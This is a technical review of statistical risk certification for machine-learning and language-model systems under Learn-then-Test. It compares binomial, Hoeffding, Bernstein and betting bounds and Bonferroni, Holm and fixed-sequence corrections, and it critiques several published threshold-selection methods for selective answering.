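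Bernstein's inequality can improve on Hoeffding by using the variance of the loss. Farzaneh and Simeone use it to give the p-value exp(−nΔ² / (2σ² + 2Δ/3)), where Δ = α − R̂ and σ² is the variance. The user rarely knows the variance, and their two suggested substitutes both have problems. The worst-case value of 0.25 gives 0.54 for 2 errors in 200 cases, slightly worse than Hoeffding's 0.53, and it is also worse for every other count below the limit. Using the observed variance gives 0.0010, which is less than half the exact probability and so is not a valid p-value. A valid empirical Bernstein bound includes an allowance for the error in estimating the variance. In Basu's version, that allowance alone is 6.1 percentage points for 200 cases and δ at 5%, so the bound could not certify a 5% limit even with no errors.

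### Nine bounds on four datasets

Basu measured how much the choice of bound matters in a personal assistant system. A small classifier guesses what the user wants, such as the weather or a change to the lights. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, the system gives a stored response, and otherwise it sends the request to a large language model. The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong stored response. The risk is the share of such mistakes among all requests, including those sent to the large model, so the number of cases is fixed and the binomial bound applies.

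The study compared nine methods, each combining a bound with a way of handling the 100 candidate thresholds. Four of the nine tested the thresholds in the same fixed order, so any differences among them come from the bound. The table shows the share of test requests that the system could answer from storage with a 5% risk limit and δ at 10%:

| Bound | MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | CLINC-150 | Banking77 |
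|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases | 549 | 134 | 11,250 | 6,468 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5% | none | 79.0% | 59.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 67.3% | none | not reported | not reported |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.9% | 5.5% | 82.2% | 64.0% |
| Betting | 83.9% | 5.5% | 85.7% | 65.5% |

The betting bound treats each case as a bet against a claimed error rate and rejects the claim once the winnings are large enough. It also works when a case can count as a partial error.

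The gap on MASSIVE is large because, with 549 cases, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.6 percentage points to the observed risk, so a threshold can pass with at most 2 errors. The exact test allows 20. On CLINC-150, which has about twenty times as many cases, Hoeffding's margin is only about one point, and changing the bound makes much less difference. The choice of bound therefore matters most to users with a few hundred labels.

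Basu's discussion of the results doesn't always match the reported numbers. Basu describes Clopper–Pearson and empirical Bernstein as level on MASSIVE at limits of 5% and above. But at the 5% limit, the system answered 83.9% of requests with Clopper–Pearson and 67.3% with empirical Bernstein, and at the 10% limit it answered 100% and 94%. Basu also calls the betting bound provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson, but at a 1% limit on MASSIVE, the system answered only 6.0% of requests with the betting bound and 48.5% with Clopper–Pearson.

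The betting bound's 3.5-point lead on CLINC-150 is probably due to chance or to a detail of the implementation, since Basu divided each dataset only once. When losses are 0 or 1, the error count contains all the information about the risk, and the most powerful test rejects for low counts. With 11,250 cases, rounding to whole errors barely reduces the exact test's power, so another valid method can do better on a particular dataset, but not noticeably better on average.

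The single split also limits how well the study can test the guarantee. On MASSIVE and NyayaBench v2, no certified threshold exceeded its limit on the test half, across all nine methods and 18 combinations of α and δ. But these results all reuse the same two splits, so they are a weak check on a failure probability of 10%. On the other two datasets, whose confidence scores were simulated, 9 of 324 results exceeded the limit, all by less than one percentage point.

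The remaining methods provide partly different guarantees. One protects against a change in the mix of requests after deployment. Another limits the average loss among the worst fifth of cases, and it certified nothing on MASSIVE at any limit up to 20%. A low share for these methods results from their stronger requirements and doesn't mean that their bounds are poor.

### The binomial test as a Bayesian rule

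Some systems use a Bayesian rule instead of a p-value. The user starts with a prior distribution for the error rate, updates it with the calibration results, and certifies a setting if the resulting posterior gives at least 95% probability to error rates at or below the limit. The usual choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which has the same effect as having already seen *a* errors and *b* correct answers. After *k* errors in *n* cases, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

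Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, point out that the binomial test belongs to this family. They work with accuracy, for which the matching prior is Beta(0, 1). For the error rate, the prior is Beta(1, 0), equivalent to one imaginary error and no imaginary correct answers. The posterior is Beta(k+1, n−k), and its 95% quantile is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

This prior is very pessimistic. It puts so much weight on error rates near 100% that its total weight is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Someone who accepted it could say that a setting with 4 errors in 200 cases has a 95% probability of a risk below 4.52%, but the Learn-then-Test guarantee alone does not support that statement.

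The more common uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all error rates as equally likely at the start. It adds one imaginary correct answer to the binomial test, so its bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound for k errors in n + 1 cases. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), adds half an error and half a correct answer. These differences seem tiny, but they matter when errors are rare:

| Prior for the error rate | Error-free cases needed for a 5% limit | Probability that a setting with a 5% risk has no errors in that many cases | Most errors that pass in 200 cases |
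|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 0), the binomial test | 59 | 4.8% | 4 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 58 | 5.1% | 4 |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 38 | 14.2% | 5 |

An upper bound computed with the uniform prior can fail slightly more than 5% of the time. With the Jeffreys prior, the failure rate can be well above 5%, because that prior adds only half an imaginary error to the observed count, while the binomial test adds a whole one.

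Brom and Weigang measured the effect on models that choose among options described in text. They treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, repeatedly drew calibration sets of 500 or 1,000 from it, and checked each chosen confidence threshold against all 2,000. When both rules tested thresholds in the same fixed order on sets of 1,000, the uniform prior let the models decide at most 3 more requests per 1,000 than the binomial test did, and it missed the accuracy target at most about 0.1 percentage points more often.

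One comparison of the uniform and Jeffreys priors used a looser procedure, which checks every threshold and keeps the lowest one that qualifies. The uniform prior kept the failure rate within 5% in all 24 combinations of model, target and calibration size. The Jeffreys prior let the models decide up to 245 more requests per 1,000, but it exceeded the 5% failure rate in 5 of the 24 combinations. The looser procedure has no guarantee with either prior, so the uniform prior's results may not hold on other datasets. A user who needs the guarantee can use the binomial test, which lets the models decide almost as many requests as the uniform prior does.

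## What does the Bonferroni correction guarantee, and what does each extra candidate cost?

In the five-prompt example, the prompt with 3 errors passed because its p-value of 0.0090 was just under the Bonferroni level of 0.01. Adding a sixth prompt would have lowered the level to 0.0083, and the prompt with 3 errors would have failed however the sixth performed. The stricter level makes the guarantee cover every prompt at once, even though all of them ran on the same cases.

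### Why shared cases do no harm

If a thousand users each draw their own 200 cases and test the same ten prompts, each at level 0.005, a prompt whose true error rate exceeds the limit will pass for at most about 5 users. Even if all ten prompts exceed the limit, we should expect at most 50 false certifications in total, so at most about 50 users will have one or more. If some users get several, fewer users are affected.

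The general argument uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the grid contains m bad candidates, then

P( at least one bad candidate passes ) ≤ m · δ/N ≤ δ.

This argument holds however the p-values are related. When candidates are tested on the same cases, their p-values usually rise and fall together, but they can also move in opposite directions. Suppose two prompts treat borderline cases in opposite ways, so that one is right whenever the other is wrong. A sample that makes one prompt look better than it is will then make the other look worse, so their false certifications rarely coincide. The probability of at least one false certification is therefore close to the sum of their individual probabilities, which the correction already allows for.

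The middle term of the inequality is often much smaller than δ. If 80 of 100 candidates meet the limit, only 20 can cause a failure, so the failure probability is at most 1%. But the user doesn't know m, so they have to plan for all N candidates.

### The same correction as a set of upper bounds

Since the exact test and the Clopper–Pearson bound always agree, the user can also apply the correction by computing N upper bounds, each with failure probability δ/N. By the union bound, all N hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified set contains the candidates with bounds at or below α.

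For the five prompts, the bounds at a level of 0.01 are 4.14% for 2 errors, 4.93% for 3 errors and 5.69% for 4 errors. All five bounds hold at once, so the user can pick any prompt and rely on its bound. The user could deploy the prompt with 2 errors and report a limit of 4.14% instead of 5%, or decide after seeing the results that 6% is acceptable and deploy the prompt with 4 errors. The failure probability δ must still be fixed in advance.

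*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recommends this construction for privacy audits. An auditor attacks a model by guessing which records were in its training data, and the attack's error rates give a lower bound on how much the model leaks. The guesses depend on a threshold, and many auditors try several thresholds and report only the highest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed earlier audits and found that these uncorrected results contradicted the model's proven privacy guarantee up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Their correction needs bounds on two error rates at each threshold, so they divide the failure probability by 2m for a grid of m thresholds. The divisor is the number of bounds that must hold, which can be larger than the number of settings.

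### The price of a larger grid

The table below shows the effect of the correction with 200 cases and both α and δ at 5%. The last two columns give the power of the test, which is the probability that one particular good setting passes.

| Candidates on the grid | Most errors allowed in 200 cases | Power if the true risk is 1% | Power if the true risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 63% |
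| 2 to 5 | 3 | 86% | 43% |
| 6 to 21 | 2 | 68% | 24% |
| 22 to 123 | 1 | 40% | 9% |
| 124 to 1,426 | 0 | 13% | 2% |
| 1,427 or more | none can pass | 0% | 0% |

The number of errors a candidate can make and still pass falls in steps as more candidates are added, because errors are whole numbers. Adding a sixth candidate lowers this number by one for every candidate, and adding the next fifteen doesn't change it. With 1,427 or more candidates, even a candidate with no errors fails, because its p-value of 0.000035 is just above 0.05/1,427.

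How many cases would a perfect score need? A setting with risk α makes no errors in n cases with probability (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ/N and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

| Candidates | Error-free cases needed for a 5% limit | Upper bound after 200 error-free cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 1.49% |
| 10 | 104 | 2.61% |
| 100 | 149 | 3.73% |
| 1,000 | 194 | 4.83% |

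With a 5% error limit, each additional error-free case multiplies the p-value by 0.95, so 45 of them shrink it about tenfold. A grid ten times as large therefore needs only 45 more error-free cases, whether it grows from 1 to 10 candidates or from 100 to 1,000. With a 1% limit, it needs 229 more.

Because of this logarithmic growth, the correction has little effect when there are many labelled cases. With 10,000 cases, a single candidate passes with an observed error rate of up to about 4.6%, and one of 1,000 candidates passes with up to about 4.2%. With 200 cases, the same change in grid size lowers the highest passing rate from 2% to zero. *I-CALM* (2026) certifies a cut-off for a language model's uncertainty, above which the system withholds the answer. It uses a grid of 101 cut-offs and describes the penalty for a finer grid as slight. Whether the penalty would still be slight with ten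 times as many cut-offs depends on the number of labelled cases.

The distance between a setting's true risk and the limit usually affects the number of cases needed more than the size of the grid does. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a group of users or requests needs to have an 80% probability of passing an exact test. The paper certifies groups rather than settings, but it divides δ in the same way. For a 10% limit, a true error rate of 5% and δ at 5%, a single group needs 179 cases. Each group needs 287 cases when there are 5 groups, 450 when there are 50, and 600 when there are 500. With 50 groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the requirement from 450 cases per group to 13,407. Each group needs its own cases, but the candidates in Learn-then-Test can share one calibration set, so a user with 50 settings that err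 5% of the time would need only 450 cases in all.

### Where the slack comes from

Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate is typically far below δ. The union bound might seem to be the culprit, since it counts a calibration set twice when two bad candidates pass on it. For independent tests, however, this double counting is negligible. The probability that none of N independent tests makes a false certification at level u is (1 − u)^N, and setting this to 1 − δ gives the Šidák level:

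u = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

There is little reason to use the Šidák correction instead of Bonferroni. For 100 candidates, the Šidák level is 0.000513, compared with Bonferroni's 0.0005. In the running example, a perfect score would pass on grids of up to 1,463 candidates instead of 1,426. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies two error rates of a system that restores industrial images, calculated its bounds with both corrections, and in one run they were 16.7% and 16.2% either way. With no correction, each bound was one percentage point lower and still missed its target. Šidák also requires an assumption about dependence that is hard to defend when all candidates are tested on the same cases.

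Most of the slack has other causes. One is rounding, since the number of errors allowed must be a whole number. With 100 candidates, a candidate passes if it makes at most 1 error. One whose true error rate is just above the 5% limit passes with probability 0.00040, although the correction allows 0.0005. With ten candidates the gap is wider, because the probability is 0.0023 and the correction allows 0.005.

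Candidates far from the limit are a larger source of slack in the Bonferroni bound. The correction gives each of them a full share of δ, but settings that meet the limit can't cause a failure, and clearly bad ones almost never do. On a grid of 100, a setting with an 8% error rate passes about once in a million calibration sets. If the grid holds 5 settings just above the limit, 45 at 8% and 50 good ones, the failure probability is at most about 0.2%.

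Bonferroni can be even more conservative when neighbouring candidates are correlated. Suppose a user enters the same prompt 100 times. One test at the full 5% would be enough, but Bonferroni allows only 1 error instead of 4. The failure probability drops to 0.04%, and if the prompt's true error rate is 2%, its chance of passing falls from 63% to 9%. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81 are nearly as redundant, since they usually lead to the same decision.

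A larger grid can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the user adds. A setting with a 2% error rate passes with probability 63% when tested alone. With ten copies of it in the grid, the chance that any passes falls to 24%, but with ten equally good settings that err independently, the chance that at least one passes rises to 93%. A user with 200 cases is better off testing a few quite different prompts than many rewordings of one, and can use the training data to remove near-duplicates before the test.

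The correlation is hard to exploit after the fact. Farzaneh and Simeone describe the Westfall–Young method, which shuffles the data many times to estimate how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance, and they suggest shuffling the labels in classification tasks. But shuffled labels simulate a model with no skill, which is wrong about 90% of the time in a ten-category task, whereas the null hypothesis here is an error rate just above 5%. For a model with no skill, every p-value would be close to 1, so the method would set its cut-off close to 1 and accept almost any setting. To protect the user from settings that exceed the error limit, the method needs a way of shuffling that reproduces error rates near that limit.

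The slack doesn't make it safe to drop the correction either. In *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a grid of eight settings, with both the risk limit and δ at 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of their mathematics problems, testing each setting at the full 10%, without correction, led to a choice above the risk limit in 17.5% of splits, compared with 3.4% for a corrected test. They measured risk on the half of the problems not used to choose the setting, and noise in that measurement inflates both figures. The gap is still large for a grid of only eight closely related settings.

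### Dividing δ unequally

The union bound requires only that the shares of δ add up to at most δ. A user can give a promising candidate a larger share than the others, as long as they choose the shares without using the calibration labels. This is called weighted Bonferroni.

Suppose our user has 100 prompts and one favourite, perhaps because it did well on an earlier project. If the favourite gets 4% of the total δ = 5% and the other 99 split the remaining 1%, the favourite can pass with 4 errors, as if it were alone, but the others can pass only with none. If the favourite instead gets 0.95% and the others split 4.05%, the favourite can pass with 3 errors and the others can still pass with 1, as they could with equal shares. This is possible because equal shares left part of δ unused due to rounding, and the new division gives that part to the favourite.

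Unequal shares of δ help only if the candidate given the largest share is as good as the user thinks. Angelopoulos and colleagues advise concentrating δ on the candidates most likely to pass. The extreme version of this advice is to test candidates in a fixed order, each at the full level δ, without dividing it.

### Holm's method

Another weakness of equal shares is that a candidate keeps its share of δ after it has passed. Holm's method divides that share among the remaining candidates. The user sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. If all the earlier candidates pass, the user compares the last p-value with the full δ.

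Suppose five prompts make 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 errors in 200 cases. Bonferroni certifies the first four, whose p-values are below 0.01. Holm also certifies the fifth, because once the first four have passed, it compares the last p-value, 0.026, with 0.05. In the original example, with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 errors, both methods certify only the first two prompts, because the third prompt's p-value of 0.026 is above Holm's threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.0167.

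The looser levels are safe because a false certification still requires some bad candidate to have a p-value of δ/m or less, where m is the number of bad candidates in the grid. When the first bad candidate passes, only good candidates have passed before it. There are N − m of those, so at least m candidates remain and the level is at most δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m bad candidates has such a low p-value is at most m · δ/m = δ, however the p-values depend on each other.

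Holm certifies every setting that Bonferroni certifies and sometimes more. But if Bonferroni certifies none, neither does Holm, because it starts by comparing the smallest p-value with the same threshold and stops if that comparison fails. Holm also makes no difference to a user who deploys the certified setting with the fewest errors. It helps when the user wants a cheaper or faster setting that passes by a smaller margin.

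Lee and colleagues had such a case with language models that generate several words of a block in parallel, where looser thresholds make the model faster but less reliable. Their risk is the probability that the default setting answers a problem correctly and the faster one does not. On 1,012 mathematics problems, with seven settings, a 7% limit and δ at 10%, one fast setting had a p-value of 0.0190. It failed Bonferroni's level of 0.0143 but passed Holm's, which had risen to 0.025 because three settings had already passed. The setting chosen with Holm produced 17.4% more text per model run than the default, compared with 3.9% more for the one chosen with Bonferroni. One of the three earlier passes was the default, whose risk is zero by definition. Leaving it off the grid would have raised Bonferroni's level only to 0.0167, so the fast setting would still have needed Holm to pass.

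Holm's method certifies its extra candidates only for the limit α fixed beforehand. The simultaneous upper bounds let a user change α after seeing the results, but running Holm's method at several limits and choosing among them does not carry the same guarantee.

Hochberg's method can certify candidates in some cases where Bonferroni and Holm certify none. It uses Holm's levels but starts from the largest p-value and works down. When a p-value meets its level, the method certifies that candidate and all those after it. If all five prompts make 4 errors, each has a p-value of 0.026. Bonferroni and Holm certify none of them, while Hochberg certifies all five because it compares 0.026 with 0.05. The method assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a specific sense. Candidates tested on the same cases may well satisfy this assumption, but the user can't verify it from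 the calibration results.

### Refining the grid after seeing the results

Suppose a user tests ten thresholds on a coarse grid, finds the fewest errors near 0.80, and adds ten more thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85. Dividing δ by 20 is not enough to keep the guarantee, because the user chose the new thresholds after seeing the calibration results. With a different calibration set, the user could have added thresholds in another region, and the union bound has to cover every threshold that the user might have added.

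Choosing the grid using the same data as the test can greatly increase the chance of certifying a bad prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true error rate of 6% and err independently. A user scores them all, keeps the ten best as the grid, and corrects for only ten candidates. Any prompt with 2 errors or fewer then passes. A single prompt has a 0.04% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is 33%. Correcting for all 1,000 candidates would have reduced that chance to about 0.4%.

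The user can decide which thresholds to run along the way if the correction counts every threshold on the list from the start. If the list contains 100 thresholds and each is tested at level δ/100, the user may start with ten, look at the results, and then choose which others to run. The guarantee holds whichever thresholds the user runs because, with probability at least 1 − δ, all 100 upper bounds hold simultaneously, including those the user never computes.

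For candidates that can't be listed beforehand, such as prompts rewritten in response to earlier errors, the user needs fresh calibration cases for each round. Each round's certificate then holds on its own, but a guarantee for all rounds together requires dividing δ among them. For example, two rounds at 2.5% each would keep the total at 5%. *RubricWorld* (2026), which repeatedly edits the scoring guide that a language model uses to grade answers, distinguishes the certificate for one edit, which accounts only for the bounds in that edit, from a joint claim, which has to account for the bounds in every round.

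## What changes when errors are counted only among the cases a model answers?

People most often use Learn-then-Test to certify a confidence threshold above which the system answers a case instead of passing it to a person. The user then wants to know what fraction of those answers are wrong, so the error rate should leave out the cases passed to a person.

The selective risk of a threshold λ is the error rate among the cases that the system answers:

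R(λ) = P( error | score > λ ).

A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. In the earlier comparison of bounds, the risk for Basu's assistant was the share of wrong answers among all requests, which can be much lower than the share among answered requests. For example, a system that answers 80 of 200 requests and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 5% among all requests but 12.5% among those it answers.

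One complication with selective risk is that the number of answered cases depends on the threshold and varies from one calibration set to the next. Two errors in 200 cases gave a p-value of 0.0023 at a 5% limit. If the system answers only 100 of the 200 and makes both errors there, the p-value is 0.118 and the threshold fails. With the threshold in *ThinkJev*, the system answered about a quarter of cases. A user with 200 calibration cases and a similar threshold would have about 49 answers. Certifying a 5% limit takes at least 59, even if all of them are correct.

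The other complication is that raising the threshold can increase the selective risk. Suppose a model's cases fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Share of cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40% | 2% |
| Below 0.7 | 50% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the system answers half of all cases and 3.6% of its answers are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only the first group, and the selective risk rises to 10%. A higher threshold never increases the number of errors, but it removes correct answers too. The selective risk falls only if the removed cases have a higher error rate than those that remain.

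Groups like the first one do occur. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that draws eight answers to each medical question from a language model. On the MedQA exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong for 100 of them. Agreement is a popular measure of confidence, but it can't separate these 100 errors from the 646 correct answers because all 746 have the highest possible score.

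### Why the exact bound still works

For a threshold fixed in advance, the binomial test needs only one change, which is to replace n with the number of answered cases. Write M for that number and K for the number of errors among them. The p-value is

p = P( Bin(M, α) ≤ K ),

and p is 1 if the system answers nothing.

In the proof, each calibration case consists of a score and a record of whether the model was wrong, and these pairs are independent draws from the same population. If we know only which m cases scored above λ, those cases are independent draws from the population of answered cases, so each is an error with probability R(λ). Given M = m, the number of errors K therefore has a Bin(m, R(λ)) distribution.

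If R(λ) is above α, the earlier argument for the exact p-value applies to each possible value of m, so P(p ≤ u | M = m) ≤ u. Averaging over the values of M gives

P(p ≤ u) = Σ P(M = m) · P(p ≤ u | M = m) ≤ u.

The p-value is therefore valid even though the number of answered cases is random. The same reasoning applies to the Clopper–Pearson bound. *I-CALM* contains a version of this proof for its language-model thresholds.

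The proof does not assume that the score is good. If the score is useless, few thresholds will pass, but the guarantee still holds. Within a case, the score and the error may depend on each other in any way, and the score is useful only if they are related. The guarantee does not cover a score trained on the calibration labels, because the pairs would then no longer be independent draws.

### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

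Users often don't know in advance which scores are typical, so they set thresholds by rank, for example at the 60th-highest score in the calibration set. The threshold is then random, but the number of cases above it is fixed at 59 if no two cases share a score.

When the case with the 60th-highest score sets the threshold, the 59 cases above it are independent draws from the population of cases scoring above the threshold. The 60th case is not, because its score is exactly at the threshold, where the error rate may differ from the average among answered cases. If the model is always right at that score, counting the 60th case adds a correct answer that provides no evidence about the others.

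Counting only the cases strictly above the threshold solves this. Wang and colleagues prove it by conditioning on the threshold's value and on which cases lie above it. Given both, all we know about the cases above is that their scores exceed the threshold, so the number of errors among them is still binomial. The deployed system must also answer only when the score is strictly above the threshold.

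Counting the extra case usually makes little difference. At worst, it has the same effect as adding one imaginary correct answer. A user who counts 59 error-free cases would then have only 58 genuine draws, and a system with a 5% selective risk gets 58 in a row right 5.1% of the time, slightly more than the 5% allowed. For an error limit α, the extra case can multiply the failure probability by at most 1/(1 − α), or about 1.05 when the limit is 5%. This calculation assumes that no scores are tied. Language models that state their confidence often produce ties by repeating round numbers, but the strict count remains valid for them. If the user fixes the thresholds in advance, cases exactly at a threshold may count as answered, as long as the deployed system also answers them.

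The user still has to correct for the number of ranks. Wang and colleagues used 20 coverage levels for each of two groups of questions, so they divided their δ of 5% by 40. For the unanimous MedQA questions, they built a new score that measures whether the eight explanations support each other and whether the model keeps its answer after reading evidence against it. With a 15% limit, the model answered 55% of these questions on average at the certified threshold, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate on test data did not exceed the limit in any of the 50 random splits.

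Answering all the unanimous questions would also have met the limit, since only 13.4% of the answers were wrong. But each calibration half held only about 373 of these questions, so a threshold that answers all of them can pass at the corrected level only if at most 35 answers (9.4%) are wrong. With a larger calibration set of 875 unanimous questions, the system answered 89%.

### The 2017 selection algorithm

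Several of these ideas appeared before Learn-then-Test. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, which finds a threshold for a trained classifier as follows:

1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case and count the errors among cases at or above it.
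3. Compute the exact binomial upper bound on the selective risk, with failure probability δ divided by the number of search steps.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

This binary search takes about log₂ m steps, or 8 for 200 cases, so each bound has a failure probability of δ/8. Correcting for all 200 possible thresholds would require δ/200. At a 5% limit, using δ/8 requires 99 error-free answers, compared with 162 for δ/200.

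The proof of this saving has a gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv treat each threshold in the search as fixed, apply the binomial bound to it, and add up the failure probabilities of the steps. But the labels determine every threshold after the first, so the second step can test either of two thresholds, the third any of four, and so on. A union bound has to cover every threshold the search might test, which is nearly all m of them, as with a grid refined after seeing the results.

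Part of the result still holds if the thresholds are fixed in advance and the selective risk never rises as the threshold rises. Call a threshold bad if its risk exceeds the target, and good otherwise. If a good threshold fails its test, the search moves to higher thresholds, which are all good. So when the search first passes a bad threshold, every good threshold it tested earlier must have passed and every bad one must have failed. These outcomes determine a single search path, which has at most log₂ m steps and does not depend on the labels. A union bound over those steps then limits the probability of passing any bad threshold to δ.

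This argument doesn't hold when the selective risk can rise with the threshold. If a good threshold fails by bad luck, the search can move towards higher thresholds that are bad. The published proof therefore doesn't rule out that the algorithm breaks its guarantee more often than δ, though this doesn't prove that it does. A cautious user would correct for all the thresholds the search could reach. They would also need to check the final bound, because the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed.

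A separate problem is that the published bounds are lower than the algorithm's formula gives. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the algorithm to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.1%. With the threshold selected for a 1% target, the model answered 78.2% of these images with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. They report an upper bound of 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5%. A classifier with a 0.99% risk would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, and the formula requires that probability to be below 0.01%. The other five targets show similar discrepancies. On about 5,000 separate test images, the error rate was below the reported bound for all six targets, but one split of the data can't support a claim of 99.9% confidence.

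*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses the algorithm to decide which molecules a program can identify from mass spectra without an expert's review. The paper describes the algorithm as computing a bound at each candidate threshold and keeping the threshold that accepts the most cases. If the algorithm does test every candidate, it must divide δ by the number of candidates, not by the number of steps in a binary search.

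### Grids fixed in advance

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided a label-dependent search by fixing the thresholds first. In an early demonstration of Learn-then-Test, they used a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their grid had 1,001 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. They set the risk limit at 15% and δ at 10%. For each of 100 random splits, they calibrated on 5,000 images and measured the selective risk on 45,000 others.

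They dropped every threshold that answered fewer than 25 calibration images. Those thresholds could not have passed with Bonferroni, because passing at level 0.1/1,001 with a 15% error limit requires at least 57 answers, even with no errors. The cut-off matters more for methods that test thresholds in a fixed order at the full δ, starting with the strictest. Without it, they would stop at a threshold with almost no answers.

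The recent study *I-CALM* uses a fixed grid of 101 uncertainty cut-offs, mentioned earlier under grid size. It prompts GPT-5 mini to answer factual questions from the PopQA dataset and state its confidence in each answer. If the model first replies that it doesn't know, it must also give a best guess, so every question has an answer that the threshold can accept or reject. One prompt sets the scoring at 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for a reply of "I don't know". The full I-CALM prompt adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

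With δ at 5% and a fifth of the questions for calibration, about 2,850, the certified thresholds gave these results on the remaining questions:

| Limit on wrong answers | Points only: answered | Points only: wrong among answered | Full prompt: answered | Full prompt: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | – | none certified | – |
| 20% | 25% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| 30% | 44% | 25% | 43% | 24% |
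| 40% | 61% | 35% | 58% | 34% |

The observed error rates are 3 to 6 percentage points below the limits. Part of the gap comes from the correction for testing 101 thresholds. With 600 answered calibration questions and a 20% limit, a threshold can pass with at most 88 errors, or 14.7%. A single threshold chosen in advance would need no correction and could pass with up to 103 errors, or 17.2%.

The study attributes the fact that no threshold was certified at the 10% limit to the small calibration set and the Bonferroni correction. The model's overconfidence may matter at least as much. The thresholds certified for the 20% limit required a stated confidence of at least 0.88 or 0.94, depending on the prompt, and 14% to 17% of the answers they accepted were still wrong, so more data would not certify them for a 10% limit. A stricter threshold might have a low enough error rate, but it would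 need at least 73 answered calibration questions to pass, even with no errors.

At every limit that either prompt could meet, the full prompt answered fewer questions than the points-only prompt. A user choosing between the two prompts after seeing these results has 202 settings, not 101, and should divide δ accordingly. Because the study used a single split, the table can't show how often the certified thresholds exceed their limits.

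### Does COIN pay for choosing a threshold?

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use the same kind of threshold for question-answering language models, but without a Bonferroni correction. They compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for each uncertainty threshold at the full δ of 5% and look for the largest threshold whose bound meets the limit. They justify this by saying that the selective risk is "typically non-decreasing" as the system accepts more uncertain answers.

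The formal definition, one of two different rules in the paper, chooses the largest threshold for which that threshold and all stricter ones pass. This is a form of fixed-sequence testing. It needs no further correction if the user fixes the thresholds in advance, and it doesn't require the risk to be monotone. Taken literally, the rule would certify nothing, because the model answers too few cases at the strictest thresholds for them to pass. The user therefore has to choose in advance a starting threshold at which the model is likely to answer enough cases.

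The section on implementation instead describes choosing the largest threshold that passes, whether or not the stricter ones do. This rule allows many chances to pass by luck, even when the risk is monotone. Suppose a model's answers are wrong slightly more than 5% of the time at every level of uncertainty, so the risk is flat and the assumption in *COIN* holds. A user with 200 calibration cases sets both α and δ to 5% and tries a threshold at every possible number of answers. Every threshold exceeds the error limit, but the probability that at least one passes is about 11.7%, more than twice the 5% that δ allows. A larger calibration set would add thresholds to try and raise this probability further.

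In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues report the error rate among accepted answers over 100 random splits, for five language models on two sets of text questions. The average stays below the limit, but it doesn't show how many individual splits exceeded it, so we can't tell how often the software's rule fails. The experiments also don't show which rule the software used.

On multiple-choice questions about common sense, with the model Vicuna-13B and a 25% error limit, the version with the exact bound kept 79% of the correct answers, while the version with Hoeffding's looser bound kept 92%. Any threshold that passes with Hoeffding's bound also passes with the exact one, so the exact version can't accept fewer answers from the same split. The gap probably comes from the scoring, which counts a split as zero if its test error exceeds the limit, though the paper presents it as a benefit of choosing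 a different bound. If both versions used the same 100 splits, the exact version must have exceeded the limit on test data in at least 13 of them.

The test error is a noisy measure of the true risk, so those 13 splits don't prove that the guarantee failed. When the calibration and test sets are the same size, as they were here, even a single threshold that only just passes a valid test will have a test error above the limit about 12% of the time. A simulation with known true risks would show whether the guarantee failed or the excess came from noise in the test error.

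## When can a fixed testing order replace the Bonferroni correction?

One of the two rules in *COIN* uses fixed-sequence testing, which tests candidates in a set order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no Bonferroni correction, however many candidates there are, but an early failure rules out all later candidates.

Suppose our user can let a language model reason for a long, medium or short time before it answers. Short reasoning uses the least compute, and the user expects long reasoning to be the most accurate. The user fixes the testing order as long, medium, short before looking at any calibration labels. On the 200 cases, the model makes 2, 4 and 4 errors at these settings, so the p-values are 0.0023, 0.026 and 0.026. Each is below 0.05, so all three settings pass and the user can deploy short reasoning. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for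 each p-value would be 0.0167, and only long reasoning would pass.

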